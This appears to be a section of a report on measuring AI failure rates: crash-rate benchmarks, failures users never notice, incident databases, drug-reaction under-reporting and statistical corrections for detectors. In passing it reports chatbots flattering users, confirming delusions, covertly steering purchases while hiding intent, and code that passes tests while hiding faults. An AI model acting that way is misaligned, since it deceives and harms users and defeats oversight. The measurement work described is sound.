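The human figure includes a correction for crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, a figure it takes from a 2023 study by Blincoe and colleagues for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be 74%.

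Waymo acknowledges that one national correction may not suit every city. Police recording varies widely between places. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites studies in which police recorded 37.7% of road casualties in France but only 2.3% of non-fatal outpatient injuries in Hyderabad. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons of police-reported crashes, noting that Californian records systematically miss crashes that damage only property.

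Some miles are also riskier than others. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the company weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. The benchmark also has to use the same unit as the fleet's count. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

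Injuries also depend on how many people are in the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the automated vehicle was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless vehicles and 66% of those with human drivers. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that gap.

In an independent check, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) corrected for unreported crashes without adjusting the human counts. They read descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Results by city ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo's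 driverless cars crash less often than people*.

That study could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. To estimate mileage for the whole industry, Mengesha and colleagues first interpolated between Waymo's public milestones. They got about 170 million miles by December 2025, close to the 170.7 million that Waymo disclosed, as cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

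Scaling up to other companies was harder. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. But a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if all companies crash equally often per mile. They estimated 5.4 incidents per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4, and 68% alone about 7.5. The rate falls either way, but some of the fall may be an artefact of reporting. Teoh and colleagues note that the US regulator raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so companies no longer had to report some minor incidents.

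The numerator and denominator of an incident rate can also cover different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it counts incidents from several jurisdictions and only miles driven in California. Including incidents from outside California raises the rate, and it cannot be compared directly with rates from mandatory crash reports.

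Quasi-induced exposure compares crash risk without mileage data by using how often vehicles are struck as a measure of how much they are on the road. Jang applied this method to rear-end crashes above a severity threshold and found that automated vehicles were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were the one struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. The method would mislead if automated vehicles braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often.

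A chatbot developer could try something similar by comparing the number of dangerous requests a model answered with the number it refused. If the developer's detector caught answered and refused requests equally well, the developer could estimate the failure rate per dangerous request without knowing total traffic. Repeated attempts would complicate the result. If the model refuses a user four times and then answers, its failure rate is one in five per request, but the user has still obtained the dangerous answer.

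## Failures that no one notices when they happen

Even with exact usage figures, a developer can only record failures that a person or an automated system detects. Often nobody complains, because the user sees nothing wrong or the harm affects someone else. The table lists five ways a failure can go unnoticed.

| Why no one complains | Who could notice, and when | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
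| The user believes a false answer | An expert, at once; the user, only if later events contradict it | The answer, with no sign that it is false |
| The user likes a harmful answer | A reviewer, at once; the user, perhaps after acting on it | The whole exchange, often with thanks or a thumbs-up |
| The harm falls on someone else | The victim, on discovering it | The request and the output, but rarely what happened next |
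| The damage comes later | A specialist who inspects the work, or whoever is there when it breaks | The faulty work, if the developer still has the log |
| The harm builds up over many conversations | Family or doctors, after weeks or months | Many ordinary-looking conversations |

### Convincing wrong answers

People are bad at noticing that an AI assistant is wrong unless someone tells them the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. For the first four, the assistant either always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. In one experiment, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer.

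When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been wrong changed their minds on the fifth question 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that had always been right. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the students more suspicious. The assistant that had always been wrong changed their minds 48% of the time and the other 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

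Real users seldom find out quickly whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't already know. The results of financial advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or political questions never get a decisive answer.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School found similar trust in wrong answers when they gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot designed to be wrong some of the time, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes. People without the chatbot got about 46% of the problems right. Accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first of their experiments, people who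 consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong advice. They therefore rejected at most about a fifth of the wrong answers, and many people who reject an answer never report it.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people's accuracy was 27% without the model's advice and 9% with it. Their willingness to answer "I don't know" was 44% without the advice and 3% with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the 9% to only 16%.

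These figures probably overstate how often users accept everyday errors, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard. Someone who asks about their own street, for example, will notice a wrong answer. The chance of noticing also depends on the user. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that participants who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. If the same holds outside the experiment, a product's most regular users may report the smallest share of the errors they encounter.

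Survey results are more reassuring. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These answers are compatible with the experiments, since a person who checks one answer in twenty also checks "some of the time".

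Users also miss deliberate steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed. Calculator hacking is similarly hard to notice because the answer may look fine and the user doesn't see how the model produced it.

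### Harmful answers that users like

A user may also welcome the failure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They studied "disempowerment", which occurs when an interaction leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it.

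One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe case of reality distortion, for example, is one in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusion or fabricates information. Anthropic published these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
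|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

On a test set with human labels, over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. However, a moderate case rated as severe is still within one level. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if the grader rated just 5% of moderate cases as severe, they would make up about a quarter of the severe count.

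Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because some users never realise what happened and others don't come back to the chat to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

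User ratings would have been a poor way to find these cases. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations with signs of distorted values or actions got below-average ratings, but this is partly circular because regret was one of the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A developer that relied on thumbs-down ratings to detect failures would therefore miss many of these cases, and complaints could even fall because the model had become more flattering.

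Training a model on approval could make such failures more common, but the evidence is mixed. For 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

### Harm to someone else, or much later

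Sometimes the user has no reason to complain because the system harms someone else. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The students got the images they asked for, and the harm fell on girls who had never used the app.

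A victim in such a case may go to a school, the police or a newspaper. The developer's logs may contain the request and the image, but someone has to connect them to the complaint, and the victim may not know which app produced the image. A fake image that spreads through a school is far more likely to reach a newspaper than a false answer that one person believes, so Li and colleagues' finding doesn't show that most failures harm third parties.

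When damage is delayed, even the user may be satisfied at first. For example, a coding agent might write a login check that passes every test but accepts a certain malformed password. The user publishes the software, and a year later a security researcher or an attacker finds the fault. The original conversation contains the faulty code, but by then other people may have edited the program, and everyone may have forgotten that an AI model wrote that part.

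The log may also be gone by the time anyone notices the failure. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends over 2025 because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. If a developer deletes logs after three months, it can't trace a fault that takes a year to appear unless the customer kept a copy.

### Harm without a single event

Some harms never produce an event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases. Sexualised depictions were the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

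Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most. Dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems build up in private and "rarely generate a discrete reportable event", so the databases probably undercount them. Journalists, litigants, regulators or companies supplied every account in the data, and none came from a child. The databases' definitions also make slow harms less likely to be counted. Li and colleagues note that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden".

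In one case of slow harm that did become public, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that in such a case, the relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.

This is a problem for any count that defines a failure as one output or action. If no single reply meets the definition, even a perfect reviewer who reads each reply separately will record nothing. The developer needs a definition that covers a longer period, such as a month of one person's conversations, and must measure exposure in person-months to match. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

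### Why scaling up the count does not help

Suppose a model produces 100 failures in a quarter. Fifty are obvious, such as deleted files, and the developer records 40% of them. The other 50 are false answers that every user believes, and the developer records none. The record then contains 20 failures. If the developer knows the 40% rate for obvious failures and uses it to estimate the total, it gets 20 / 0.4 = 50, which is the correct number of obvious failures but only half of all failures.

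With no false alarms, the central equation for two classes of failure is

**expected recorded count = exposure × (r₁p₁ + r₂p₂)**

where r is the failure rate of each class and p its recording probability. If p₂ is zero, r₂ has no effect on the count. The developer would expect 20 records whether there were 50 hidden failures, none or 5,000. Dividing the 20 records by the average recording probability of 20% would give the correct total of 100, but to know that average, the developer would already have to know that half of all failures were hidden.

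A recording probability slightly above zero is hardly better than zero. If there were 50 hidden failures and the developer had a 1% chance of recording each one, it would record 0.5 on average and would have a 61% chance of recording none. Dividing the number of records by 1% would then give an estimate of 0 hidden failures from no records, or 100 from one record.

A forecast of 100 failures would be exactly right but would seem twice too high. Trends in the count can also mislead. If an update cuts obvious failures from 50 to 25 but raises hidden ones from 50 to 100, the expected count falls from 20 to 10 while the true total rises from 100 to 125. The scaled count is still a fair test of a forecast for obvious failures alone, so developers should forecast the failures users are likely to notice separately from those they are unlikely to notice.

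### Looking for failures without waiting for complaints

**Follow-up surveys** ask users days or weeks later how an answer turned out. They can reveal regret, or damage the user has since discovered, but not a false belief the user still holds or harm to a stranger. Even a direct question may get few useful answers. When Salvi and colleagues asked about bias right after the task, more than three-quarters of the people the chatbot had steered reported none. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some may have kept the book because they liked it, so this is weak evidence about how people would react to learning of a serious error.

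Surveys may be better at comparing models than at finding individual failures. In a no-feedback experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The assistant that was wrong in all of the first four conversations averaged 4.0, and the one that was right in all four averaged 3.0, even though both were about equally persuasive on the fifth question. But an assistant that was wrong half the time also averaged 4.0, so the ratings were a crude measure.

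**Audits of random samples** don't depend on users. A reviewer can spot a harmful answer that the user loved, as Sharma and colleagues' grader did. As with simulations before release, the main limit is sample size. If the 50 hidden failures in the example occurred among a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.5 of them on average, and the developer would have to review 200,000 conversations to expect ten.

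Auditors also need more than the transcript. They have to check facts independently, or they may believe the same false answers as the users. They may have to run or attack code to find a hidden fault in it. They have to read many conversations by the same person to find slow harms, which privacy rules may forbid. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, and they recommend user interviews and studies across several sessions.

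**Outcome data from outside the product**, such as hospital records or databases of security flaws, can reveal harm that nobody has linked to AI. The Finnish vaccine study found unreported cases of narcolepsy this way. The method works best when the outcome is otherwise rare. Suppose a chatbot causes one extra case of an illness per 10,000 users, and researchers compare a million users with a million similar people who don't use it. If the illness normally affects one person in 100,000, they should find about 110 cases among users and 10 among the others, which is hard to miss. If it normally affects one in 100, they should find about 10,100 and 10,000, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

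The two groups may also differ in other ways, for instance if people who are already unwell use chatbots more. A randomised trial avoids this problem but is usually far too small to detect a rare harm. Even if researchers could show that a chatbot had caused about 100 cases, they would still need its logs to find out which replies were responsible.

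## Who reports AI failures, and how many go unreported

A failure that someone notices still goes unrecorded unless that person, and often several others, decide to pass it on. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as six successive filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and keep a record. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases got through each filter, only 1.6% would enter the database.

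The filters tend to let through the same kinds of case, so their biases multiply. If a chatbot shocks an English-speaking user who posts a screenshot, the case could easily pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue a complaint, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

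### From a complaint to a public record

The user is usually the first to decide whether to report a failure. Pressing a feedback button takes seconds, but the user gains little from it, and only the developer sees the result. Users may also like the harmful answer, as Sharma and colleagues found in their study of Claude conversations. The developer then decides whether the complaint counts as a confirmed failure and whether to tell anyone outside the company. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that voluntary reporting to a regulator won't work if fear of fines deters the companies responsible.

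A user who wants to publicize a failure can post about it, sue the company or contact a journalist. Journalists prefer new and dramatic stories, so the tenth case of a familiar failure is less likely to get coverage than the first. The probability that a failure is recorded can therefore fall as that kind of failure becomes common. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. These shifts in coverage need not match changes in how often the failures happen.

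Press coverage largely determines what enters the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that launched in 2020. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those that drew enough attention for the popular or research press to cover them. Contributors submit articles, and human editors decide what to include. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by 2026, or 84%. Most of these submissions came from people who happened to read about an incident, though some contributors also search for cases. Whether a failure enters the database therefore depends partly on what a small group of people reads.

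### What the incident databases count

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither.

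The OECD's automated monitor records far more incidents than the human-edited AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026. Stanford HAI considers the human-edited records more reliable but notes that they come more slowly and favour English-language media.

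Neither total counts individual failed outputs or actions. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, and one entry can cover many victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The same problem arises when a chatbot repeats a mistake with thousands of users. Even with perfect reporting, 100 failures with a shared cause might become a single entry.

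Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 |

The three individual cases in the OECD monitor for 2025 involved four harms. Most of the other 74 entries were duplicates or composite stories, such as articles about how chatbots tend to respond badly. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a death and a lawsuit over it months later can become separate incidents.

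The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates but a similar problem with composite stories. Of its 12 entries for 2025, three were safety tests and three were composites, one of which drew on OpenAI's statistics about users with suicidal thoughts. A language model estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two composites.

Individual cases tripled in both databases in a year, roughly in line with the estimated growth in relevant conversations, and there were so few cases that even this increase could be due to chance. Entries in the OECD monitor grew almost tenfold over the same period, so counting entries would overstate how much the problem had grown.

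Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident databases still give a reasonable lower limit on most harms, because so many cases go unreported. Such a limit can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, since unreported cases might make up the difference.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

The best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices. For each study, they calculated the share of those reactions that nobody had reported to the local, regional or national system. The median share across 37 studies from 12 countries was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

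Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, though not in every setting. In five of the general-practice studies, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In nineteen studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Reporting can vary widely even among life-threatening drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, in which the national system had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

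Newer reviews focus on why adverse drug reactions are under-reported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) review under-reporting by patients in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*.

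Some adverse drug reactions go unreported because doctors and nurses don't recognise them. In a survey of 132 health professionals, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 55 had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those 55 said they would have if they had suspected one. Respondents may have overstated their diligence, but 50 of the 132 admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected.

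The 94% figure therefore includes both reactions that nobody recognised and reactions that someone recognised but did not report. A developer who applied it to AI failures and then made a separate correction for unnoticed failures would be correcting for the unnoticed ones twice.

### Applying the drug figure to AI

In the running example, a developer forecast about 100 failures in the first quarter and recorded 6. If 94% of failures go unreported, 6 records imply 6 / 0.06 = 100 failures, which matches the forecast. But across the middle half of the drug estimates, the implied total ranges from 33 failures (if 82% go unreported) to 300 (if 98% do). Allowing for chance variation in the number of recorded failures widens the range to roughly 12 to 650. A developer who can choose any figure from the drug literature can therefore make 6 records agree with almost any plausible forecast.

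AI reporting may also differ from drug reporting, in ways that could make failures either more or less likely to go unreported. Patients often have a doctor who knows what side effects to look for, while chatbot users are usually on their own. Drug companies have a legal duty to pass on reports, and they supply most of the reports in the FDA's database, according to Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017) in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*. But an AI developer may have a transcript of the failure and can search for more like it, which a drug company cannot do with its patients.

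Reporting rates can vary widely between industries. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. A bird strike is a sudden physical event, and trained airline or airport staff often find out about it. At that rate, 6 records of AI failures would mean only about 7 failures. The recording probability for an AI product has to come from that product's own data, such as an audit of a random sample of conversations.

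Reports of drug harms can also be wrong about the cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing which patients had received it. Three of the five had received a placebo. It can be just as hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide. But if a failure is defined only by what the chatbot wrote, a reviewer can check the transcript without determining what caused the death.

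### When the reported share changes

If the probability of recording a failure were constant, underreporting would distort comparisons over time very little. If a developer records 6% of failures every quarter, a doubling of the count is good evidence that failures have doubled, provided that exposure has stayed the same and the count is large enough. A change in the percentage can make these comparisons misleading. Suppose a model produces 100 failures in each of two quarters, and a newspaper story in the second leads three times as many users to report them. The expected count rises from 6 to 18, although the model is no worse.

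Pharmacovigilance specialists call this stimulated reporting. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of ADHD drugs, suggests that published warnings may have prompted more reports on two of the drugs. It attributes a broader rise in 2017 and 2018 to new rules that required companies to forward non-serious reports, a change that could raise the count without any change in the drugs.

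Safety alerts do not always increase reporting, though. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, compared reports after real FDA safety alerts with reports after sham alerts used as controls. Among 100 drugs, reports increased by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Most FDA alerts had no clear effect on the total. But a front-page story about a chatbot may reach many more users than a regulator's notice does, so this result gives AI developers only weak reassurance that publicity won't increase reports of failures.

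A developer can check for stimulated reporting, in which publicity increases the number of reports, by sorting reports by the date of the failure. If publicity caused the increase, some of the new reports will probably concern failures from before the news coverage. The developer can also compare the number of reports with regular audits of random conversations, because publicity doesn't affect an auditor's chance of finding a failure. If reports triple while the failure rate in a large enough audit stays level, an increase in reporting is the more likely explanation.

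Reporting might also change simply because a product gets older. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber found that UK reports on seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of their second year on the market and then declined. This pattern is called the Weber effect. Weber thought the decline came from fewer reports of mild reactions, because reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant from year to year. UK guidelines at the time also told doctors to be especially alert during a drug's first two years, which may have contributed to the pattern.

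Later evidence mostly goes against the Weber effect. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters, then stayed roughly level for the rest of the four years. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six showed a significant one. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company with an interest in such data, but Arora and colleagues similarly found that none of 15 cancer drugs followed the classic pattern. Some drugs do fit the pattern. In *Diverging Safety Signals*, reports on one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy peaked at the end of the second year.

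However, the study of 62 drugs had no data on how much each drug was used, so its steady report counts could hide falling rates per patient. Arora and colleagues divided reports by estimated sales for seven of the drugs they studied, and the rate fell in the second year for five of them. Doctors may have lost interest in reporting familiar reactions, or they may have learned to use the drugs more safely.

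For AI models, the slow start in reporting may matter more than any later decline. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only about seven months after GPT-5. If reports about AI also took three quarters to reach their usual level, a developer would often replace a model before then. Comparing a new model's first quarter with an older model's third would also make the new one look safer than it is.

### What the law requires companies to report

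The law requires some failures to be reported instead of leaving the decision to users and journalists, but current laws cover few failures. The table shows the scope of these laws, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, and the dates the reporting duties begin.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | 2025 |
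| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | January 2027 |

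ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives the starting dates for SB 53 and for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The later EU dates come from an amendment, in effect since July 27, 2026, that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026). Few reports under Article 73 are therefore likely before the end of 2027. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

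These laws would probably miss most of the failures in the running example. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison gas and the person does nothing with them, there may be no serious incident to report. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Even if every company complied fully, outsiders would not get a count, because neither the EU rules nor the two state laws require anyone to publish the reports.

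A company's duty to report also begins only when it knows about the incident. If it detects one in ten of the incidents that the law covers and reports all of those, it obeys the law but leaves 90% unreported. A company that improves its monitoring will have more to report and may look less safe than a competitor that barely checks. The EU tries to address this with a separate duty to monitor systems after release, but the rules don't specify how companies should analyse what they find.

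### Proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the US to find lessons for AI. They suggest that governments may need one system to learn from incidents and another to hold companies accountable, because a company that expects a fine has less reason to be open. They also recommend collecting reports from several groups. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of staff, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Most reports of wildlife collisions come through one central system, but air traffic employees supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7%.

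For AI, that could mean separate channels for users, a developer's own staff and the businesses that build products on its models. Each new channel would increase the probability that a failure is recorded, so counts would rise even if the number of failures did not. A developer that adds a channel should count reports from the old channels separately so that it can compare one quarter with the next.

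Some harms are too private or too widespread for any system of individual reports to capture. For these, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies. Their example is self-harm. Few people will file a report about a conversation they had with a chatbot during a crisis.

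## Automated detectors and the errors they put into the count

Because many failures go unnoticed or unreported, developers also search for them automatically. An automated grader can check millions of conversations, including those nobody complained about. But it also makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, these mistakes can far outnumber the real failures.

### Screening in stages

Running a strong model over 100 million conversations is expensive, so developers often screen them in stages. A cheap filter, such as a keyword search or a small classifier, discards most of them. A stronger grader reads the rest, and people read the conversations it flags. In one search of its records, Anthropic used a simple scan to narrow about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

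Suppose the filter passes two-thirds of failures and 2% of harmless conversations to the grader, which flags three-quarters of the failures and 0.5% of the harmless conversations it receives. Together, the two stages flag 50% of all failures and 0.01% of all harmless conversations. Using two stages is effective at reducing false alarms, but the grader cannot catch the third of failures that the filter discarded.

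This system has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that a detector does not flag, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 1 in 10,000 here.

### Correcting the flagged share

Some flags are real failures and the rest are false alarms, so

**flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

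where the true share is the proportion of conversations that contain a failure. The right-hand side equals true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Subtracting the last term and dividing gives

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a grader flags failures and harmless conversations at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information.

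The correction works well when the thing being counted is common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If a grader with these error rates called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected share would be (0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 8.1%. If it called less than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would give a negative number, which the study replaces with zero.

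The correction can be large even for fairly common events. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. A related correction, based on human review of the model's labels, reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

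Another method skips sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of conversations, and the grader's flags on the remaining traffic refine the result:

**estimate = failure share in the sample + λ × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in the sample)**

In the basic version, λ is 1. Suppose people find failures in 9.5% of 1,000 sampled conversations. The grader flags 12.5% of the sample but 12% of the other traffic, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many failures, so the estimate drops by half a percentage point to 9.0%. A refined version called PPI++ uses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. If the grader is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

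Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, even the basic version is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. In simulations where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were only 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. When they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points, which made them almost useless.

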